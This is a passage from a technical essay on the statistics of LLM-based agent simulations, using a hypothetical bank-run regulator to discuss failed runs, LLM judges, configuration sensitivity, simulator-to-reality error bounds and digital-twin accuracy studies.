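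Blando and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running an openly available model on their own machine, partly so that changes to an external service could not affect the simulations. A regulator who does this can archive the model and the software and use both again next year. However, she must provide the hardware and can use only models whose developers allow copying.

### Runs that never finish

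Some runs produce no result, for example because a model refuses to answer or replies in the wrong format too many times, or because the game master repeats itself until the program reaches a limit. If researchers discard these runs and start new ones, the estimate describes the probability of the property among runs that finish. This can differ from the simulator probability if the runs that break are unusual.

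More complicated runs are probably more likely to fail. *ARIA* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents test the infotainment software of cars. Its developers ran six test scenarios five times each. Scenarios that needed one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. Most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error, and the runs of a scenario that reached a verdict agreed with each other. In the bank simulator, a panic makes a run more complicated because depositors send more messages, prompts grow longer and the game master has more to resolve. The runs with a panic, which matter most, may therefore also be the most likely to fail.

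Suppose the regulator started 1,040 runs, of which 40 failed, and the 12 occurrences were among the 1,000 that finished. If she counts all 40 failures as mass withdrawals, she has 52 occurrences in 1,040 runs and an upper limit of 6.3%. The claim of "at most 2%" holds only if no more than one of the 40 failed runs would have ended in mass withdrawals. The 4% failure rate is more than three times the rate she is trying to measure, though it would go unnoticed in many software projects.

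Failure rates can be much higher than that. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) used language models in many configurations to answer survey questions in place of human respondents. In its second study, only 53 of 66 configurations produced enough usable output for the main analysis, because some models refused to state a person's gender, age or race. Among those 53, the number of simulated respondents with complete answers ranged from 6 to all 500.

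Hiding failures is no better than dropping them. In the bank-run model by Rajan and Ruaño, the code treats an invalid reply as "stay", so each one makes a panic slightly less likely. The regulator could widen her property to "customers withdraw over 20% of deposits, or the run fails". An upper limit on the probability of this wider property also holds for the original one, but it will be too high to be useful unless failures are very rare. To make them rare, she can have the program repeat a failed call up to five times and then apply a default action. These rules are part of the configuration, so she has to set them before the first run.

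### When a language model decides whether the property held

Suppose that the regulator wants to know how often a false rumour of fraud spreads among the depositors, and that a language model reads the 1,000 transcripts and finds such a rumour in 12. This judge makes two kinds of mistake. Let $s$ be its detection rate, the share of transcripts with a rumour that it flags, and let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the share of transcripts without one that it flags anyway. If $p$ is the true rate of the property, then the judge flags a share

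$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

of the transcripts. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With $q = 1.2\%$, $f = 1\%$ and $s = 0.9$, the true rate is about 0.2%. Most of the flagged transcripts contain no false rumour, even though the judge labels about 99% of all transcripts correctly.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact binomial interval to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The paper defines "harmful" by an "oracle", which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The bounds are correct for whatever the oracle labels as harmful. If the oracle is a classifier that makes mistakes, the bounds apply to its labels, including the wrong ones, and more runs do not reduce this error.

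The correction is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate when the event is rare. If the false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the true rate would be 0.8%, and if it were 1.2%, the true rate would be zero. Estimating a false-positive rate of about 1% to within 0.3 percentage points would require people to read about 4,200 transcripts without a rumour. The regulator could far more easily have someone read the 12 transcripts that the judge flagged and discard the false alarms.

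For a safety claim, the cases the judge missed matter more than its false positives. False positives can only raise the flagged rate, so the true rate is never above $q/s$. With a detection rate of 0.9, the regulator's upper limit of 1.94% for $q$ becomes 2.15% for $p$, and the claim fails. She also has to show that the judge's detection rate is at least 90%. To do so with 95% confidence, she needs 29 transcripts with a real rumour, even if the judge catches every one. (Strictly, she must also divide the 5% of tolerated error between the limits on $q$ and $s$.) If such rumours occur in 1% of runs, collecting 29 takes about 2,900 runs. She could write some herself, but invented examples may be easier to detect than real ones. Where possible, it is better to define the property so that code can check it.

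### Testing one agent in Schelling's model

Agents inside a simulation can misread their situation too. Blando and colleagues tested for this before they ran their version of Schelling's model. Their grid has 20 by 20 cells, about 80% of them occupied, and an agent counts as happy if at least 70% of its neighbours belong to its own group. All agents but one compare group labels directly. The other reads a message from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". Its prompt describes it as loving blue, or red, and disliking other colours. For each neighbour, a language model must call one of two functions, one to add to the count of similar neighbours and the other to add to the count of different ones. Ordinary code then decides whether the agent is happy and moves it if not.

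Blando and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 in four sizes, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), at temperature zero. They gave each size four test messages, three times in the blue role and three times in the red role. The table shows the outcome for blue, then red. "Stuck" means the model did not finish its answer in a usable way.

| Size | States that it likes blue, not red | Sky is beautiful, fire is not | Sky is beautiful | Three neighbours at once |
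|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | correct / stuck | correct / wrong | wrong / wrong | correct / too few calls |
| 2 billion | correct / correct | correct / wrong | correct / correct | stuck / stuck |
| 4 billion | correct / correct | correct / correct | correct / correct | correct / correct |
| 9 billion | correct / correct | correct / correct | correct / correct | correct / correct |

These tests were enough to reject the two small models, but they are weak evidence for the large ones. Only the last column resembles the task in the simulation, and each large model passed it six times in six attempts. At 95% confidence, this allows a failure rate of up to 39%, because a model that fails 39% of the time passes six independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. The failure rate in the simulation could be even higher, because the six attempts were two prompts repeated three times each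 at temperature zero, so they are hardly independent, and because an agent in the simulation can have up to eight neighbours instead of the three in the tests.

Blando and colleagues chose the language model with 4 billion parameters for its speed and estimated the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps. They required 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1, and 20 runs of each version were enough. The share rose from about 0.65 to about 1 with or without the language model. They found no significant difference using a t-test at every step and concluded that the language model does not change the simulation's dynamics.

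The experiment was almost bound to reach this conclusion, because one of the roughly 320 agents on the grid makes up only 0.3% of the population, while an interval of width 0.1 spans 32 agents. Even if the language model had misjudged every neighbour, the direct effect would have been far too small to see. A t-test may also find no difference because there were too few runs to detect one. To show that two versions are practically equal, an analyst has to choose a tolerable difference in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If each estimate is accurate to ±5 points, that interval is about ±7 points, so the data could show at most that the versions are equal to within about seven points, or somewhat better if the intervals came out narrower than required.

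The same runs could have provided a much sharper test. Each of the 20 runs included 61 language-model calls, or 1,220 in total, and the ordinary rule gives the right count every time. If the program had compared the model's count with the rule's on every call and found no mismatch, the upper limit on the error rate would have been about 0.25%, assuming independent errors. This kind of check is possible only when the correct answer is known, and no rule determines whether a given depositor should panic.

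The experiment's 20 runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it, or 7.3 seconds per call. At that speed, the 18,445 runs that Hoeffding's formula requires for ±1 point would take about 95 days, even with only one language-model agent on the grid. One run of the regulator's simulator, with its 9,000 calls made one after another, would take 18 hours, and 1,000 runs would take about two years. To finish sooner, she would need many machines running in parallel or a faster model, which would be a different configuration.

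### Choosing a configuration

Everything so far concerns the probability under one configuration. The regulator had to choose that configuration, including the temperature, and she could have defended many others. If a model gives a candidate word the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with a probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. If "stay" and "withdraw" are single words and the only candidates, a depositor who withdraws 3% of the time at temperature 1 does so about 0.1% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 15% of the time at temperature 2. An analyst might choose either of these settings without much thought.

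*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows the consequence with an artificial population of 25 agents whose true mixture of strategies is known. It measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. At temperature 1, the distance between the estimated and true mixtures fell from 0.21 after one round to 0.008 after 100 rounds. At temperature 3, it was 0.057. The estimates had converged just as well, but on the wrong mixture, so a narrow confidence interval around them would not have revealed the error.

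The position paper recommends a check called simulation-based calibration. The analyst draws parameters at random, generates data from them, runs the inference on those data and records where each known parameter ranks among the inferred values. If the method is right, all ranks are equally likely. A chi-squared test, which measures how uneven the ranks are, gave values between 5.2 and 9.9 with the correct temperature, below the critical value of 16.92, and values above 1,500 with the wrong one. The check works well here, but it needs a known truth to compare with. In the regulator's simulator, no temperature is correct by definition. Her certificate is valid for whichever temperature she fixed beforehand, but the result depends on that choice.

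Changes that look cosmetic can have larger effects than this. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player trying to maximise its own payoff, written as plain prose, a descriptive list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated in 98.2% of their decisions when the persona was in prose and 23.0% when it was a list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The accompanying table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, with 30 runs per version. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

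| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game's instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Interaction between agents can magnify these differences. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against four fixed opponents, such as one that always cooperates. The change was 75 points when it played against a copy of itself, presumably because each player reacts to the other's defections. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the switch when they played against themselves, but DeepSeek was less so. If the regulator tests only how a single agent responds to a rewritten prompt, it therefore won't know how much a whole run will change.

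She also can't rely on a published list of the settings that matter. The same team also simulated 100 social-media users with fixed opinions and measured how much they interacted with people who agreed with them. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the number of posts in a user's feed made a significant difference with GPT-5.2, but the probability that a user was active in a given round did not. In the later paper, also with GPT-5.2, the probability of being active made a significant difference and the number of posts did not. Chance or differences in the set-up could explain the disagreement.

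Cummins's survey simulations varied just as much. He simulated 85 real people who had answered questions about their belief in a just world and their gut feelings towards black and white Americans. He used 252 configurations, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt and whether the questions came together or separately. The correlation between the two scales ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, compared with 0.26 among the real respondents. One configuration of GPT-3.5 came close, with 0.24 at temperature 1, but with other settings unchanged it gave 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Random draws cannot explain most of this spread, since the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero covered the same range. In the reanalysis with 66 configurations, a measure of agreement with the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, while the original study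 had found 0.72. Cummins cautions that different choices may matter in simulations where agents interact.

An analyst with this much freedom can try several configurations and report the one that gives the answer they want. Suppose the regulator tries ten, and the simulator probability is just above 2% in all of them. The chance that at least one produces 12 or fewer occurrences in 1,000 runs, which would give an apparently valid certificate, is about one in three. Each interval is correct for a configuration chosen in advance, so the error comes from choosing among configurations after seeing their results.

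Ye and colleagues propose an audit to make such choices visible. Their checklist, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), covers 13 kinds of choice. Five concern how the program presents the same content to the model, such as format, wording and the order of instructions. The other eight concern the simulated world, such as the network or the number of agents. The analyst states the claim, picks the changes to test and decides in advance what would count as preserving the claim. If a result depends on the share of insured deposits, it is still useful, because the regulator can restrict her claim to banks with a similar share. If it depends on bullet points, she learns something about the program but little about banks. Ye and colleagues want more checks for more ambitious claims, and the most for claims that guide policy.

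In the simplest version, the regulator lists ten reasonable configurations, runs all of them and claims "at most 2%" only if every one passes at 95% confidence. She doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because she would make a false claim only if a configuration above 2% passed its test, which has a chance of at most 5%. She could use far fewer runs by picking a configuration at random for each run, but an average of 1.2% could then come from nine configurations in which the event never happens and one in which it happens 12% of the time. If the simulator probability were 1.2% in each configuration, the chance that all ten passed with 1,000 runs apiece would be about 0.4%. To raise that chance to 90%, she would need nearly 4,000 runs per configuration, or about 40,000 in total.

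## What it takes to carry a result from the simulator to the world

Suppose the regulator generates a new population for every run, accounts for every failure, and gets a passing result in all ten configurations. She can then say with 95% confidence that the simulator probability is at most 2%. To say anything about real depositors, she needs one more premise, a limit $\Delta$ on the simulator error:

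$$|p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}| \le \Delta$$

With this premise, the real-world probability is at most 2% plus $\Delta$. The limit has to come from outside the runs, for example from an argument about how far the simulator errs at each step, a comparison with past cases, or a set of models broad enough to include the real world.

### Why more runs do not help

Once the regulator has fixed a configuration, the probability of each possible simulation run depends only on the program. These probabilities are the same whether mass withdrawals follow 1% or 99% of comparable real announcements.

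Suppose a formula turns the runs into an upper limit $U$ on $p_{\text{real}}$ that is valid at 95% confidence whatever $p_{\text{real}}$ is. If $p_{\text{real}}$ is 100%, $U$ must be 100% in at least 95% of samples, because any lower limit would be wrong. But the samples have the same distribution whatever $p_{\text{real}}$ is, so $U$ must be 100% at least 95% of the time for every other value of $p_{\text{real}}$ too. Similarly, a two-sided interval must contain 0% in at least 95% of samples and 100% in at least 95%, so in at least 90% of samples it contains both and everything between them. Both results hold for any number of runs.

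The language model learned from text about real people, including accounts of real bank runs, which is a fair reason to expect some agreement between the simulator and the world. But the simulation runs do not show how close that agreement is. An analyst could assign probabilities in advance to the possible combinations of $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$, then use the simulation runs to update her opinion of $p_{\text{real}}$. The size of the update would depend on how strong a link she had assumed between the two.

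Machine learning has a similar problem, called domain adaptation, in which a program learns from one source of data and then has to work on another. One correction is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this can greatly improve the results on one task and badly damage them on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the available training data, so nobody can tell from the data which will happen.

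### From histories to probabilities

One way to get $\Delta$ is to compare whole histories. Suppose the regulator records real and simulated months in the same form, such as the amount withdrawn on each of the 30 days. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest gap in probability for any one event. "Over 20% of deposits are withdrawn within 30 days" is one such event, so its two probabilities differ by at most $d$:

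$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

Bian and Abate (2017) state this in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* for every time-limited property in a temporal logic like the one the regulator uses. Their proof is one sentence long, because each such property defines a fixed set of histories.

They also explain the distance $d$ through a guessing game. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose whether to show an observer a real history or a simulated one, and the observer guesses which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d$, which is 63% if $d$ is 26 percentage points. The game can reveal a bad simulator, since an observer who is right 90% of the time in the long run shows that $d$ is at least 80 points. But it can't establish that a simulator is good, because an observer who does no better than chance may have missed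 the differences.

Any uncertainty about $d$ adds to the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$. If the regulator has a 95% limit on each, she can claim only 90% confidence in the sum of the two limits.

### How errors accumulate

The regulator may find it easier to judge the simulator's error one day at a time. Suppose that, given any history so far, the real and simulated distributions of the next day's record are at most $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation distance. A technique called coupling then gives a limit on the distance for the whole month.

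Suppose a real depositor would withdraw tomorrow with probability 3%, and her simulated counterpart with probability 4%. The two distributions share 3% on "withdraw" and 96% on "stay", or 99% in total. We can therefore draw the two decisions as a pair that agrees 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, the real depositor stays and the simulated one withdraws. Each still withdraws with her original probability. The same construction works for any two distributions, and if they are $\varepsilon$ apart, the pair agrees with probability $1-\varepsilon$.

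Now draw a real month and a simulated month together in this way. Both start from the same announcement, and after the first day they agree with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they agree, they have the same past, so the same limit applies to the second day. After $T$ days they are still identical with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. Identical histories either both have the property or both lack it, so its two probabilities can differ only by as much as the chance that the histories have separated:

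$$d \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon$$

If the simulator's error is 1% a day, the total error after 30 days is at most 26 percentage points. The regulator's two-sided interval ended at 2.1%, so the real-world probability could be as high as about 28%. Her one-sided limit of 1.9% gives almost the same answer, so it no longer matters which one she uses. To keep the total error under one point, she needs a daily error of no more than about 0.03%.

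Even 1% a day is a demanding standard, because it applies to all 300 depositors together. If each real depositor independently had a 3% chance of leaving on a given day, and each simulated one had a 4% chance, the distributions of the number of departures that day would be over a third apart. To guarantee 1% for the whole day with the same formula, the regulator would need each simulated depositor's probability to be within about 0.003 percentage points of the real one.

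A better proof could not give a lower limit, because Bian and Abate construct a case in which the difference is exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. In a bank version of their example, real journalists have a 1% chance each day of obtaining the bank's internal figures, and publication always causes mass withdrawals the same day. The simulator never generates such a leak, and without one, depositors stay in both the simulator and the real world. The probability of mass withdrawals is then zero in the simulator and 26% in the real world. For most simulators the difference is probably smaller, since some errors cancel out and others concern details that do not affect withdrawals. But a regulator who wants to rely on a smaller difference has to know something about the errors besides their size.

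Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured this kind of accumulation in three small simulated worlds with fixed rules, where each step has one correct result. When a language model predicted a software team's backlog one step at a time, it made its first mistake at step 2.3 on average. Across the three worlds, it completed none of 24 sequences of 20 steps without an error. At 95% confidence, it would complete at most about 12% of such sequences, which implies an error rate of at least 10% per step if the rate is constant. The models tested were small enough to run on consumer hardware, and several of the researchers work for the company behind the software they recommend instead. That software has a language model write the rules as a program and then checks the program. This method made no errors in the same 24 sequences. It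 suits the regulator's account balances but not depositors' behavior, because nobody can write down the correct rule for when a depositor panics.

### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions work best, have studied the same problem for longer. The program often practises in an imperfect model of its environment. In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved the "simulation lemma", which gives an upper limit on the error in the expected total reward when the model's individual steps are slightly wrong. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this error grows with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the total reward, so some researchers let the program practise in the model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

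The square arises because an early error can affect the reward at every later step. Suppose the regulator wanted the average number of days with queues outside the bank. With a step error of 1% a day, her figure could be wrong by about 4 days out of 30, or about 15 days out of 60, so doubling the period nearly quadruples the error. For a yes-or-no property, the limit on the error rises only from 26 to 45 percentage points, because the property counts once per history.

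Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual version of the lemma is too pessimistic. It adds a full new error at every step, as if histories that had already separated could separate again. With an error of 1% a day, its limit on the error in a year's count of days with queues is over 660 days. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. They obtain the same $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ as the coupling argument, though written differently because their measure of error is twice the total variation distance. Their limit is about 268 days, and they prove that no smaller limit holds in general.

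These proofs assume that the next step depends only on the current state. They still apply to depositors, who remember earlier events, if the state is defined as the entire history so far. The condition on $\varepsilon$ then has to hold after every history, including those with weeks of panic that no real bank has gone through.

The formula also appears in a footnote to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers prove an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, they write, the system will meet the specification over $n$ real steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is the transfer inequality with the simulator's probability of a violation set to zero, because the proof rules out any violation inside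 the model. They use the footnote to answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately, since a guarantee can account for the model's errors. But developers still have to justify the bound on those errors, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error of 0.1% per step, it falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

A proof with a narrow margin can fail because of a tiny modelling error. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write rules for moving around a grid and PRISM to check them. In the paper's model, each move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. One illustrative rule list has at least an 82.2% chance of reaching the second of three goals before the third, and the requirement is 80%. If the task takes 20 moves,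 the margin of 2.2 percentage points allows an error of about 0.11 points per move. If the real success rate were 69.8% instead of 70%, this calculation would no longer guarantee that the rules meet the requirement. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to their models.

### Why the distance is so hard to measure

The regulator could try to relax the condition that $\varepsilon$ holds after every history. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the situations in the data. That version adds a term for how much the behaviour under study differs from the behaviour that produced the data, so a regulator testing a new disclosure rule would have to allow for that difference too. She could instead bound the total variation distance by averaging each day's error over histories the simulator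 produces and adding up the 30 averages. She can generate as many of these histories as she likes, but to measure the error she would have to know what real depositors would do on, for example, the twelfth day of an invented month, which nobody can observe.

She could instead collect real months and compare them with simulated ones directly. Even if she reduces each day to one yes-or-no entry, such as whether over 1% of deposits left, there are $2^{30}$ possible histories, or about a billion. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) analyses how many samples such comparisons need in the worst case with $n$ possible outcomes. Even if the regulator knew the simulator's distribution exactly, she would need on the order of $\sqrt n$ real months, about 33,000, to test whether the real distribution is the same or clearly different. Her simulator is certainly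 not a perfect copy, so she needs to test whether the two distributions are close or far apart, which takes on the order of $n/\log n$ real months, or about 50 million. She would need fewer if a handful of histories accounted for most of the probability, as they might in a sample of calm months, but there are far too few real announcements in any case.

Even with a complete description of both systems, the distance would be hard to calculate. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unseen states and produces a visible symbol at each step. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of these models, whether the distance exceeds a given threshold. Approximating the distance is #P-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. The impossibility result applies to histories of unlimited length.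 Over 30 days, a computer could in principle go through every history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of days.

Checking rough summaries along the way is much easier, but it can miss an enormous error. Bian and Abate construct a two-step example, adapted here to the bank. Depositors' anxiety has whole-number levels from 0 to 100, and each level is also the percentage chance of mass withdrawals. Since neighbouring levels are almost the same, an analyst treats them as equivalent, which puts all the levels into a single category, "worried". The announcement always produces level 0 in the simulator and level 100 in reality. The analyst sees a perfect match because depositors become "worried" every time in both, even though mass withdrawals never happen in the simulator and always happen in reality.

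### Matching only the property

The regulator does not need the whole distribution of histories to match. The total variation distance covers every event in the record, including events that make no difference to her decision. If the game master opens every run with an article in a newspaper that does not exist, and the record includes the newspaper's name, the distance is 100 points, even if the simulator gets the probability of mass withdrawals exactly right.

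Her claim requires only a limit on the simulator's error for that one property. The number of real cases she needs does not depend on how many histories are possible. By Hoeffding's formula, 738 independent cases are enough to estimate the real frequency to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 1,337 are enough for 20 properties at once. She is unlikely to have even 738 comparable bank announcements, so in practice she would have to learn from the simulator's errors in other scenarios.

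A match on one property also supports fewer conclusions than a match on whole histories would. The simulated depositors might be too nervous and the game master's bank managers too reassuring, so that the two errors cancel. The simulation would then give the right rate of mass withdrawals under the present rules. But if the government raised the deposit insurance limit, the depositors would react while the managers' statements might not change, and then the errors would no longer cancel.

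### Probability for an event that happens once

If $p_{\text{real}}$ is a frequency over a class of cases, the regulator can estimate it by counting. Suppose six of 100 comparable announcements led to mass withdrawals. If the cases are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval is 2.2% to 12.6%, which is evidence against the claim that the rate for the class is at most 2%.

But her bank belongs to many classes. Perhaps 13 of the 100 banks had as large a share of uninsured deposits as hers, and two of these suffered mass withdrawals. The rate is 15%, with an interval from 1.9% to 45%. The banks in this smaller class are more like hers, but there are so few of them that the interval is very wide. If she keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only her own bank, which has no outcome yet. She should choose the class before she looks at the outcomes, for the same reason that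 she fixes the configuration before the first run.

The frequency also describes the class as a whole, while her simulator represents a particular bank. Even if every simulated depositor behaved exactly like its real counterpart, $p_{\text{sim}}$ could differ from the class average because her bank is not average. For a fair comparison, she would have to simulate the other banks in the class too.

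A probability can also express a degree of belief. If the regulator believes there is a 6% chance of mass withdrawals, she would consider $6 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if they happen. This interpretation makes sense for a single bank, but a single outcome can't prove her wrong unless she said 0% or 100%. She can, however, test her forecasts as a group. Suppose she used her simulator to forecast a 2% chance for each of 100 different announcements, and six led to mass withdrawals. If 2% had been right every time and the outcomes were independent, the chance of six or more would have been only about 1.5%. This counts against her method, though it doesn't show which forecasts were too low. The evidence would be weaker if all six happened in the same week, because bank runs can spread from one bank to another, as in March 2023.

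If $p_{\text{real}}$ is a degree of belief, the transfer inequality is a rule for keeping beliefs consistent. Someone who accepts 2.1% for the simulator and an error of at most 1% a day must put the real-world probability at no more than about 28%. A colleague who thinks the daily error could be 5% can put it as high as about 81%. Both have applied the inequality correctly, and it doesn't show which of them is right about the daily error. The footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues is conditional in the same way, since it starts from having "reason to believe" that the model is wrong with at most a certain probability per step.

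## How far simulated people and societies differ from real ones

The regulator and her colleague can find out whether the simulator errs by 1% a day or by 5% only by comparing simulated people with real ones. Researchers have made many such comparisons since 2023. Most concern single answers to survey questions, for which there is plenty of real data. Far fewer concern the behavior of a whole group over weeks or months, such as a bank run.

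### Simulated copies of real people

A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a long record of one person's answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1, and its prompt contained the person's full record, about 128,000 characters. Between April and June 2025, the participants took part in 19 new studies, and their twins answered the same questions. The researchers had preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how likely people were to share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

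For each outcome, they defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's length. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The table compares the twins with three simpler methods.

| Information about the person in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
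|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means the twin missed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Twins built from the long record were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 facts such as age, income and party, though the long record did help in ranking people correctly. Newer models were no better. Of all the versions Peng and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero had the highest correlation, 0.232.

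Digital twins fall short partly because people are hard to predict. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that human answers are noisy and depend on context, which limits how well any twin can match them. Peng and colleagues also trained an ordinary machine-learning program on some participants' answers to each new question and had it predict the rest. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The program needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calls such a figure the equivalent sample size, meaning the amount of human data another method needs to do as well as the language model. By that standard the twins have some value, since they reach the same performance without anyone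 having to collect those answers.

Noise mostly cancels out in a large group's average answer, so it can't explain large errors there. The twins' average differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations per outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would estimate the average equally well. For a yes-or-no decision that 3% of people make, the standard deviation is 17 percentage points, so an error of 0.35 standard deviations would be 6 points. Guaranteeing 1% a day for the whole bank allowed an error of only about 0.003 points.

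Earlier results looked better. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and built twins from the transcripts. According to Peng and colleagues, the twins were 85% as accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, as people were at reproducing their own answers when asked again. A first test of the panel with 500 questions gave 88% on the same kind of measure. But random answers can also score well on this measure. The twins in that first test were 72% accurate, so people must have been about 82% accurate at reproducing their own answers. If random answers had been as accurate there as in the later studies, they would have scored 77% on the same measure. Both tests also relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

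### The answers of whole groups

A simulator can get individual depositors wrong and still produce the right number of withdrawals, provided that the errors cancel. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested predictions for groups. They combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, covering opinions, gambles, moral dilemmas and personality, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model had to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score is

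$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD is the total variation distance, $P$ the real shares, $Q$ the predicted ones and $U$ an equal share for every option. If 80% of people would keep their money in the bank and 20% would withdraw it, equal shares are off by 30 points. A prediction that 62% will stay is off by 18 points and scores 40. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split.)

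Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than assuming that every option was equally popular. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better. Scores rose with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference.

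The regulator's simulator would probably score below 40.8, even with the same model. Hu and colleagues got that score by having chat models state the percentages outright, as in "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". The results were clearly worse when they instead read off the probability that the model would give each answer. A simulator in which a language model plays each depositor draws its decisions from those same answer probabilities. The regulator could instead have the model state a percentage for each type of depositor and use ordinary code to draw the decisions, but she would have to test that version separately.

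Models were also fairly good at predicting answers to standard survey questions, but worse at predicting how people choose between gambles or decide moral dilemmas. On questions about conspiracy beliefs or a willingness to manipulate others, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be agreeable makes it bad at simulating people who are not. Predictions also got worse when the prompt named a specific group, by 9.9 points on average for groups defined by religious practice but only 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on more typical questions.

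### What a correlation leaves out

Many studies report only how well simulated results correlate with real ones. Suppose a bank can announce its losses in four ways, from a reassuring statement (A) to an alarming one (D). The table gives invented figures for the share of deposits withdrawn within 30 days. Withdrawals roughly follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in reality and 1 in the simulator.

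| Statement | Real average | Simulated average | Real chance of over 20% | Simulated chance of over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| B | 11% | 13% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| C | 12% | 15% | 2.3% | almost 0 |
| D | 13% | 17% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

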